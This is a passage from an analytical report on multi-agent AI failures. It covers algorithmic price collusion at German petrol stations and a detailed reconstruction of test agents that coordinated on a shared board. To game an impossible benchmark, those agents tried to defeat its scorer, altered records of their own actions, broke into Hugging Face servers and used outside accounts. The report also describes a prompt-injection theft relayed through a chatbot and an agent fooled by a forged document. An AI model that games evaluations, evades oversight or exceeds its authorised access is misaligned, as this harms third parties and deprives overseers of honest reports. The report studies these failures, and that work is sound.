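For each measure, they found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software when it already expects higher profits. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. If head office helps pay for the software, a station may adopt it for reasons that have little to do with its local market.

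Adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by about 15% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that rise at almost 40%, compared with similar markets where no station had adopted.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a 2020 working paper, Assad reported a 9% rise for stations with competitors and a 28% rise in two-station markets where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The 2025 survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* still gives 28% and credits it to the 2024 article. The two larger figures don't contradict each other because they cover different groups of markets, but neither is precise enough to use as a general estimate.

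A 40% rise in margins is also much smaller than a 40% rise in prices. Suppose a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40. Its margin would rise by about 3 cents, so a driver who buys 50 litres would pay about €1.60 more. Few drivers would notice the increase, and they couldn't tell from the receipt that software had caused it.

### Why fast reactions can keep prices high

Clark and Ershov report a clue to how this works. Once every station in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a rival's increase.

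Quickly matching a rival's price cuts can remove its reason to make them, even though matching looks like fierce competition. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre, so each earns €80 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent and wins all the other's customers. It now sells 2,000 litres an hour at a margin of 7 cents and earns €140, a gain of €60 an hour. If the rival takes five hours to match the cut, the first station gains €300. If the rival's software matches it in five minutes, the gain is only €5. The two then split the customers again at the lower price, and each earns €70 an hour, €10 less than before. At that rate, a €300 gain is wiped out in 30 hours and a €5 gain in half an hour. Against rivals that match quickly, a program that learns from its profits would find that price cuts are rarely profitable.

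This is *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. Each station's metric is profit, which is also what its owner wants, so no seller has failed in Manheim's sense. But a seller's pursuit of profit benefits buyers only while sellers compete for their business.

The study also comes unusually close to testing the software in isolation under real-world conditions. Margins didn't rise at stations with no nearby competitor, where the software was acting alone, or in markets where only some stations had adopted it, where it faced ordinary rivals. This makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the software simply being better at setting prices, for example by charging more when drivers are in a hurry, since a station without competitors could do that too.

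Still, the inference could be wrong, because some stations may have changed how they set prices for reasons other than new software. A brand that paid for software might also have introduced other policies at the same time, although these would explain the results only if they raised margins just where all the competitors had also adopted the software. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands. They also limit their findings to German petrol, where prices are unusually easy to observe.

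### Separate programs or one vendor?

The German data don't show which software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many stations there adopted one firm's product, made by a2i Systems. Two competing stations may therefore have run separate programs that learned to respond to each other, or they may have bought the same program.

The two cases call for different remedies, and one is more clearly a multi-agent failure than the other. If each station's copy sees only public prices and its own sales, the copies are separate agents even though they share code. But if the vendor uses private data from all its customers to set their prices, the system is closer to one agent that works for several competitors. Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub. Cutting the links between the customers' copies might then change little, because the coordination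 happens at the vendor.

Most of the lawsuits that Clark and Ershov describe involve competitors that used pricing software from the same vendor. By mid-2023, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 suits against RealPage, whose software sets rents for apartment buildings, claiming that it let landlords coordinate on higher rents. A similar suit accused hotel operators in Las Vegas of using a program called Rainmaker to keep room rates high. Even if a court accepted these allegations, they would be weak evidence about how independent programs affect one another.

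High prices set by independent programs are also harder to challenge in court. According to Clark and Ershov, competition law in most countries doesn't forbid a company from adopting pricing software on its own, because authorities usually look for communication between competitors. So if two programs learn to keep prices high without communicating, there may be no offence to report. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities start with a census of the software petrol stations use, which would at least distinguish the two cases.

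### Newer evidence is mixed

Coordination between algorithms might even lower prices in some markets. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) examines online sellers whose algorithms set prices and also bid for sponsored places in search results. When shoppers find it hard to compare products, sellers bid more for those places and pass the cost on to buyers. The study finds empirical evidence that prices in this situation may be lower with algorithms than under competition between fully informed sellers. A likely reason is that the algorithms bid less against one another, so sellers have lower costs to recover. If so, shoppers would gain and the platform would lose advertising income.

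The same study cites a 2022 paper by Musolff, which found that repricing algorithms undercut each other in small steps, then one raises its price sharply to get the others to follow. The prices can look competitive at any given moment, but the cycle as a whole weakens competition.

People's choices can also limit the harm. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm, and between 45% and 86% did so, depending on the version and stage of the experiment. When participants had to give up all control, prices were higher at first but fell in later rounds. Some people overrode the algorithm where the rules allowed it, and others undercut its prices, which made it less attractive to adopt. The study found only limited evidence that the algorithm led to collusion.

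This fits the German finding that margins rise only if every competitor adopts. If two sellers decide independently and each adopts 45% of the time, both use the algorithm in only 20% of markets, compared with 74% if each adopts 86% of the time. About 20% of German stations adopted the software, so independent choices would have put it at both stations in only 4% of two-station markets. The real share may well be higher because brands adopt together, but the number of agents in use can still greatly overstate how many markets are exposed to this kind of failure. The experiment may understate the risk, because companies that expect the software to be collusive and profitable have more reason to adopt it and leave it alone.

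### What carries over to language-model agents

Language-model agents can form the same kinds of feedback loops. The selling program reacted to trading volume that other traders' reactions helped create, and the petrol software reacted to prices set by other software. Neither needed to understand language or plan how the group would behave. Language-model agents are usually slower at each step than trading programs, but they can still exchange many messages before a supervisor reads the first one. Requiring a person to approve every action could break such a loop, but it would remove much of the reason to use agents.

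The harm may also be hard to see in any single transaction. The petrol-pricing software spread in 2017, and the first working papers on its effects appeared in 2020. Economists found the effect only by comparing many stations over a long period. If purchasing agents working for different companies gradually came to accept worse terms from one another, each contract could look reasonable on its own.

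Trading and pricing programs differ greatly from language-model agents, however, in the actions they can take. A trading program can only place, change or cancel an order, and a petrol-pricing program sets a price. Because trading programs act only through orders, a five-second pause could stop every E-mini trader at once. A language-model agent may be able to run commands, send email and use many websites, so no single operator could pause all of its activity. The 2010 crash showed a mild version of this problem when orders for falling shares moved from one exchange to another.

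Markets also keep far better records. For each E-mini trade, investigators had the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity and the time to the second, all from one exchange. The CFTC assembled the data it needed within a few weeks. Share trading was spread over many exchanges with different data formats, and the SEC needed about three months to build a usable database, while teams of 20 or more people interviewed the firms involved. Records of language-model agents with different owners are similarly scattered, but no regulator can demand them all. However, these agents' traces may include written messages and reasoning that help explain their actions, while trade records show only what a program did.

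## What did OpenAI's agents do in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and an account at another company that the report doesn't name. Although this happened in laboratory testing rather than in a product in use, the victims were real and had no part in the test.

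In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did and why. They had more than a thousand traces that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### A test that some agents could not pass

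The test was ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that the agent broke in. An automated scorer then passes or fails the agent. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, beginning on 7 July, and intended each to work alone.

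Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The vulnerability existed, but no one could use it to reach the flag. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators put the share of such targets at roughly 30% to 40%. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This share is lower than the creators' estimate, possibly because models had reached some of the flags by an unintended route.

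The score was meant to measure how well the models can exploit software. A higher score means more skill only up to a point, which is 700 of the 898 tasks (78%) if all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible. Beyond that point, an agent can pass tasks only by cheating, so each further pass makes the score a worse measure of skill. A perfect score would not show whether the agent can exploit a vulnerability.

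Agents with impossible tasks could have stopped and reported that they were stuck, but OpenAI says its models rarely gave up and used more forbidden methods the longer they worked. Some had budgets far beyond what OpenAI's products allow. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

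### The cheat they already had

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on an internal service that the agents shared. Other agents replied, and the service became an improvised message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those agents were at most about 6% of the "tens of thousands" OpenAI launched, if that phrase means at least 20,000.

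Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested what they seemed to need, a way to work out the correct flag for any task. Another agent later confirmed the method against a real flag. Greenblatt's summary (2026), which has the same title as the full report, says all this took less than four hours.

The agents didn't think the flag would be enough. Their instructions said that an agent would fail if it used anything except the intended vulnerability, and the paper describing ExploitGym led them to expect that a model would read their transcripts to check. An agent that had seen its flag too early considered itself "poisoned", because the transcript would show that it had cheated. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

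The agents spent the next several days trying to defeat this check, which, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented. An agent could have passed by working out its flag and submitting it.

The agents now wanted a general way to make a cheat look legitimate. Some tried to swap the program they were supposed to attack for an easier one. Others looked for ways to interfere with the scorer or change the records it might read. The agent that had started the board was running low on budget, so it passed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others.

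### From the scorer to Hugging Face

The attack began as a side project. The agent that started the board noticed that Hugging Face held a restricted collection of transcripts from a similar benchmark and asked the others whether anyone had access. On 10 July, another agent gained access to some Hugging Face accounts and shared it. Early the next morning, that agent reached internal data on a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents then left other projects to join. That afternoon, a third agent became the first to run its own commands on the company's servers. By then, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack.

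The attack slowed about ten hours later. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Why would an agent with a broken test question attack another company? Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

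| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or transcripts. OpenAI's report instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis, since most agents wanted both, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. But the investigators' reading fits the rest of the record better, because the agents could already work out any flag but didn't know how the scorer would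 judge them. Many were also confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

Several steps led from the metric to the harm. An agent was trying to get a passing score on an impossible task, so it could succeed only by cheating. It expected the scorer to reject the cheat, so it needed to know more about the scorer. Transcripts of earlier runs might help, and Hugging Face might have them. Some agents also thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer itself. Each step makes some sense given the one before, although the later ones were often little more than a hope of finding something useful.

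The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

### What training had rewarded

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release powered about 95% of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model running here with reduced safeguards, powered the rest. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

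OpenAI found that its training had also rewarded behaviour like that seen in July. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. In another exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and also received a reward.

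This is overoptimisation at an earlier stage. The reward was meant to measure whether the model completed tasks in the intended way, but the model could also earn it by breaking the environment whenever that produced the right result. OpenAI reports that probing of forbidden infrastructure increased during one training run that contributed to the internal model.

Some agents also learned in training to leave notes for one another in shared systems, even when OpenAI had not given them a collaboration tool. In a training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training with its official collaboration tool, where agents benefit from working together. An agent that had learned both habits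 would probably need little encouragement to use a message board like the one in July.

These findings come from OpenAI alone, and the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They are plausible partly because they reflect badly on the company. But a rise in the behaviour during a training run doesn't show how much the rewarded cheating contributed to the attack. Most of the cheating OpenAI found in training was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites, and the company points out that users sometimes want a model to find a shortcut.

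OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other models. The combination seems less rare than OpenAI suggests, because by its own account agents also faced tasks in training that they couldn't complete as intended. OpenAI also acknowledges warning signs from May onward, including a June alert that did not stop the evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stresses.

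### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After the investigators said so in their draft, OpenAI provided a larger set based on a simple search for every agent that had used the board. To test this set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and could trace 99 to an agent whose transcript they had. They estimate that they saw a little over 90% of what the agents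 did on the board.

OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on the seven questions the investigators would answer. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, or examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They say that, while drafting, they considered how a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

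A more serious weakness is that people read only a small part of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and in one case did not make clear that an action was malicious. Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose, although they saw no sign of it.

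Some of the agents in the attack also altered records of their own actions. The investigators found agents doing this in at least 96 transcripts, always as small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors.

The broad outline doesn't depend much on any of this. The number of messages comes from the board itself, and Hugging Face and OpenAI each have their own evidence of the intrusion. The agents' motives and the quality of their teamwork are much less certain, because the evidence comes mostly from AI-written summaries of text that is hard to interpret. OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work, so it isn't a fully independent check.

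### What did interaction add?

Agents with impossible tasks were already looking for ways to cheat when they came across one another, so interaction didn't start the cheating. OpenAI also reports that in May an agent in training used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, apparently without help. An agent acting alone could therefore have taken at least the first step towards Hugging Face.

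The board clearly let the agents pool their discoveries. One agent asked for access to Hugging Face, another found it, and a third then ran commands on the servers. Each could pass on what it knew before its run ended. An agent working alone would have had to make every discovery itself within its own budget.

The agents also divided up the work. While the main coordinator was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work derived from the coordinator's instructions.

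Some agents risked failing their own task to help the others. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer, and the agent then stopped running, so it could not use anything it learned about the scorer. Using the board, however, one agent could submit early and arrange for information about the scorer to reach the rest. After several failed attempts, one such early submission revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Agents nearing the end of their budgets usually volunteered, but one with a very large budget left also agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

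Some agents were more reluctant. The agent that invented this kind of experiment called off its own attempt because the risk to its task was too high. Another promised to take part in a different risky test, then tried to postpone it by two hours, but agreed to go ahead after a third agent urged it to keep its promise. The investigators couldn't confirm that the test took place.

Agents also joined the attack quickly. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Participation was about 20% until one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server.

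This figure is weaker evidence of group pressure than it looks, because nearly all the agents were copies of the same model, many had the same problem, and all saw the same opportunity at the same time. Given the same information, they might have made similar choices without influencing one another. Only a quarter of the agents in the motive analysis cited an assignment, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. The agents probably spread the attack more by sharing the discovery than by giving orders.

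There is also evidence that interacting achieved little for the agents. During the period studied, they never found the general way past the scorer that they were looking for. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent working alone probably couldn't have, but add that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Some of the coordination plainly went wrong, as when agents overwrote one another's work and set off false alarms. One agent announced a high-stakes step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another tried a risky experiment at a fellow agent's urging and was not heard from again.

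The board may have made many agents less likely to pass. It contained a flag that would have worked, along with repeated warnings that using it would disqualify them. They might have believed this anyway, since the instructions included much the same warning. But an agent that deliberately ruined its run to learn about the scorer gave up a probable pass.

In rare cases the agents also held one another back, though the attack itself continued. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

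Interaction among the agents very probably made the attack much larger and faster, but it's less clear that it made them better at what they were trying to do.

### Does the attack count as a multi-agent failure?

The attack on Hugging Face probably passes the isolation test. Without the board, a few agents might still have tried something similar, but hundreds could hardly have joined within hours of a single discovery. The cheating doesn't pass the test, because agents also cheated when they worked alone.

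This is a judgement from the traces, since nobody has reported running the same agents on the same tasks without letting them communicate. The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board are a poor comparison group because the investigators' transcripts cover only agents that did use it. The two groups would also differ in other ways, since impossible tasks and large budgets made an agent more likely to find the board. OpenAI ran a new test after the incident and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software of its products. But that test changed how OpenAI set up the agents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of their communication.

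The other definitions cover different parts of the incident. Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion fits best, because the agents cooperated although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The incident also meets Ma and colleagues' standard, because the traces record where the agents interacted and how this helped break the rules of the test. Manheim's definition requires an agent to hurt its own outcome because of what others do. It covers the agents that ruined their own runs, but not clearly the other attackers, and it leaves out Hugging Face's loss.

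It is harder to say whether the agents jointly overoptimised the score. They tried to raise it by means that no longer served the goal, and the attempt harmed others. But Wijk and colleagues did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions, and many agents probably stopped before submitting anything, so the score may hardly have moved. If so, someone who watched only the scores would have had no reason to suspect anything.

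The incident also can't show how often deployed agents fail. Counting incidents gives one failure, and counting the agents that took part gives about 700, but both counts come from a laboratory test with weakened safeguards and very large budgets, run mostly on a model that no customer has ever used.

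## What other failures of language-model agents in use are on record, and how many?

Public catalogues list thousands of AI incidents, but the clearest count of incidents in multi-agent settings is eight. Most of the cases with enough detail to judge are much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the catalogues count

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of all kinds of harm from AI, including fraud and discrimination. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it held 1,505 incidents on 17 June 2026, and AIAAIC, a similar collection, held 2,249. From the two collections, Wang, Zhu and colleagues selected 695 incidents in which the failure arose between an agent and a person. That rule would leave out most clashes between two agents.

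MIT's AI Risk Initiative uses language models to sort incidents in the AI Incident Database by type of risk. An older set of these labels, which the database displays on its site, has 23 classes and none for multi-agent failures. Its group for system failures contains 261 incidents, 253 of them under "lack of capability or robustness". The newer set has 24 classes, and a diagram published by NIST, the US standards institute, lists "multi-agent risks" as one of them. The written findings in the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* give no figure for that class, but report that the overwhelming majority of system failures still fall under capability or robustness.

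Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because the software must assign each incident to a single class. If one agent misleads another and the second deletes a customer's files, the software could reasonably label the incident "lack of capability" instead of a multi-agent failure. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of the labels against two human experts, but only two of the ten incidents checked were from the system-failure group, too few to show whether the software recognises multi-agent failures.

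The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news stories. It separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. Its entry *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026) covers a story about interacting agents and is classed as a hazard because the story described tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitor doesn't require entries to record how an agent was involved. Its totals therefore don't provide a count of multi-agent cases.

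Kumar and colleagues built their own registry to fill this gap. Two other catalogues also cover only agents: ROGUE-AI, by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The catalogues differ in what they admit and in how they mark a multi-agent case:

| Catalogue | Date of count | Entries | What it includes | Mark for multi-agent cases |
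|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, older MIT labels | 26 July 2026 | 988 | Public reports of harm from any AI | None |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, current tracker | 18 November 2026 | 1,600 | Incidents from the same database | One of 24 classes |
| Kumar and colleagues | 5 September 2026 | 487 | Sourced reports of agent failures, attacks and security holes | One of 12 "surfaces"; an entry can have several |
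| Wang, Alam and colleagues | October 2026 | 199 | Verified incidents in which an agent's choice caused the harm | One of ten settings: 8 incidents |
| METR | 13 June 2026 | 44 | Agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions | None |

The eight incidents are 4% of the ROGUE-AI catalogue, but this is not a failure rate. They may not all be multi-agent failures, because the setting records where an agent was working rather than what caused the harm. In three of them, the labelled cause was that an agent followed instructions from an untrusted source such as a web page or an email, which an agent working alone can also do. Some of the eight may also be demonstrations, since only 72 of the catalogue's 199 incidents caused harm in real use.

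The count could also be too low. Each incident is listed under only one setting, so a case in which agents interacted during a company's evaluation may be counted under evaluations instead. The catalogue includes an incident only if an agent's own choice caused the harm. This rule works well for a deleted database, but it could exclude a failure in which every agent's choice was reasonable. METR's list is narrower still because it covers only deliberate overreach, not accidents.

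### Failures that needed more than one agent

The clearest case comes from an engineer's blog post, *What Broke When We Let Agents Talk to Each Other*. The engineer's team ran a system for business clients in which a planner agent broke each job into steps, an executor carried them out and a reviewer checked the results. About fourteen jobs were running at once, and several used the same outside data service, which limited the whole account to 100 requests a minute.

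Eight executors reached that step within 90 seconds. Each calculated that it had room for its own 15 to 20 requests, but together they sent about 140 in one minute. The service refused about 40 of them. For more than 20 minutes, the executors kept waiting, retrying at the same time, and overloading the service again. Eight jobs stalled, and the service's provider sent a stern email.

This failure clearly passes the isolation test, since one executor with 20 requests would have been far below the limit. It also closely matches Manheim's threshold model. A cap of 12 requests per executor would have kept the combined total of all eight under 100. The engineers instead added a central broker that tracks total use and delays requests when the limit is near. The failure didn't depend on language models, though, since eight ordinary scripts with the same retry rule would also have jammed the service.

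A second failure in the same system involved converting European addresses to the US format. The reviewer kept rejecting the executor's work because it lacked standard state abbreviations, which the executor couldn't supply because the data contained provinces. A recent update sent repeated failures back to the planner, which split the task into smaller steps. When one of those failed, the planner split the work again. The job grew to 847 steps, ran for nearly four hours and cost more than $100 in model fees. A cost alert went off, but it was a weekend, and the on-call engineer took an hour and a half to respond.

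This loop probably passes the test as well, because cutting the link from the reviewer back to the planner would have stopped it. The case is less certain than the overloaded service, because a single agent might also have kept trying to meet a requirement it couldn't meet.

The post is a first-hand account with specific details of mistakes that embarrassed its author. But it is undated, names no client and includes no logs that would let an outsider check it.

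Anthropic has published messages from its experiment with an AI-run shop. Its *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, run with Andon Labs. An agent named Claudius sold snacks and other goods in Anthropic's offices, finding suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. Anthropic then added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. The two agents reported to each other in a Slack channel. The goods and money were real, but many customers were employees trying to trick the agents, so the setting lies between a laboratory test and a production system.

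Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been chatting all night. The conversations had drifted from sales to "eternal transcendence", with each agent congratulating the other in capital letters. This failure required two agents, because each message was a reply to the one before. It was very minor, as Anthropic reports no loss from it and firmer instructions eventually solved the problem.

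Similar arrangements have since spread to other businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs runs operations including a café, each with a lead agent that directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics.

### Mistakes that other agents let through

In other cases, one agent made a mistake it could have made alone, and the agents around it failed to stop it. The engineer's post describes a job that moved product data into a client's online shop. About 30% of the products had no category. The planner told the executor to fill the gaps using a reference list that didn't exist, so the executor guessed from the product descriptions. About 30% of its guesses were nonsense, which affected roughly 9% of all products. The reviewer checked only that each category was a permitted value, and approved the result. The client found kitchen mixers among the car accessories and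 phoned to complain.

A single agent could have made the same guesses, and the same superficial check would have let them through. But dividing the work may have made the mistake harder to spot, because the executor received what the planner had made up as an instruction. The engineers could have tested this by giving the whole job to one agent. Instead, they added checks, including one run by ordinary software that confirms every source in a plan exists. The changes took about three weeks to get right and probably cost more than the runaway address job.

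In a similar case from Project Vend, an employee asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, had many of the same blind spots. The manager failed to catch the mistake but probably didn't cause it, since Claudius would likely have agreed to the deal on its own.

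Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also tested the shop, and within days Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. According to the reporter's account, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, the reporters produced a fake document in which the company's board suspended the manager's powers. Claudius passed it on to the manager, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free.

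Claudius had also been easy to fool in the first phase, when it worked alone. The manager might have accepted the document more readily because it came through Claudius, but the reporters didn't test this by giving it to the manager directly. On the available evidence, one agent was easily fooled and its mistake spread to a second.

### Cases that the evidence can't settle

Anthropic had added the manager partly to stop Claudius giving away too much. Afterwards, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

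Whether customers received more or less overall depends on the starting amounts, which Anthropic doesn't give. Suppose the shop had been losing $200 a week to discounts, $100 to refunds and $100 to store credits, and the average value of a discount, refund or credit stayed the same. The changes would raise the total from $400 to $540. If it had been losing $300 to discounts and $50 each to refunds and store credits, the total would fall from $400 to $310. Anyone who judged the manager only by the number of discounts would see a large improvement in both cases.

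The agents may have improved a metric while shifting the cost elsewhere, but too much changed at once to tell. Claudius also received newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and employees grew tired of bargaining with it. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of the manager. A fair test would compare the improved shop with and without a manager.

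The ROGUE-AI catalogue includes a theft carried out through two AI systems. A trader posted a message in Morse code to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok relayed it, and an agent with access to a cryptocurrency wallet then transferred tokens. The news report that Wang, Alam and colleagues cite puts the loss at billions of tokens, not dollars.

The theft needed both systems if the wallet agent would have refused the same order directly from the trader. Judging by the attacker's behaviour, that seems likely, since there would otherwise have been little reason to involve Grok. When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the incident, none of their five current models made the mistake, but an older and weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, did. Their control removed the hazard blamed in the report rather than the other agent. Because a person planned the theft, it is weak evidence of how often agents fail together by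 accident, even if it passes the isolation test.

Moltbook is harder to assess because a post under an agent's name may not come from an agent. An entry in AgentRisk, a third-party list, describes an unsecured database that let outsiders take over any agent on the platform. The entry needs independent confirmation, but if it is correct, people could have written posts that appeared to come from agents. The security hole would not be a multi-agent failure, since it would exist even with only one agent.

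Estimating how much of Moltbook's activity came from people would require records of how each post reached the site. Even those records would not show whether an agent came up with a post itself or its owner told it what to write. Without that information, a strange conversation on Moltbook is not a confirmed multi-agent failure, and the number of registered agents is a poor measure of how much agents interacted there.

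### Figures and stories to treat with caution

Some reports of agent failures are wrong. News reports claimed that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. This was one of 253 reports that Wang, Alam and colleagues checked against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 of their records, usually to fix a number, a date or the name of a model. Another two records conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

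Statistics on the websites of companies that sell agent services need the same caution. Digital Applied, for example, published a review of the first half of 2026 that reports more than fifty public AI incidents "across the six-month window". The review was already online on 16 May, about six weeks before that period ended. The company also claims that the typical time to detect a failure fell from days to hours. A figure like this is useful only if readers can trace it to a list of incidents and see how the company chose them.

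Kumar and colleagues found that 24% of the 336 incidents in which a generative AI agent acted involved actual harm. The share rose to 40% when they left out the ten websites that supplied the most records. The top contributor, a site run by independent security researchers, supplied 75 records, none of which involved actual harm. The percentage therefore depends heavily on who publishes reports, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of risk. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

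### What is missing from the record

In the clearest cases, one organisation ran all the agents and could read their messages. The agents had fixed roles in a small team, and something visible went wrong, such as a stalled job, an unexpected bill or a bizarre conversation. These features made the failures easier to find and explain, so cases like these may be overrepresented in the public record. Where the cost is known, it is small.

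No confirmed case involves language-model agents from different companies gradually accepting worse terms from one another, or keeping prices high as the German petrol software did. None involves many personal assistants competing for the same scarce resource, like the restaurant tables in Hammond and colleagues' example. There is also no confirmed case from ordinary use in which a group of agents kept improving its metrics while clearly harming the goal. Project Vend's refunds come closest, but the figures don't show whether they qualify.

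Such failures might not produce an error message or a complaint. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs and details of an agent's tools for investigators. One owner could supply all of this for the engineer's system or Anthropic's shop, but investigating a failure between two companies' agents would require logs from both companies.

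## What do tests of interacting language-model agents find?

Tests can supply the full traces that public reports of agent failures mostly lack. Teams built for a single task are the simplest place to start, since all their agents are supposed to have the same goal.

### How many team failures need a team?

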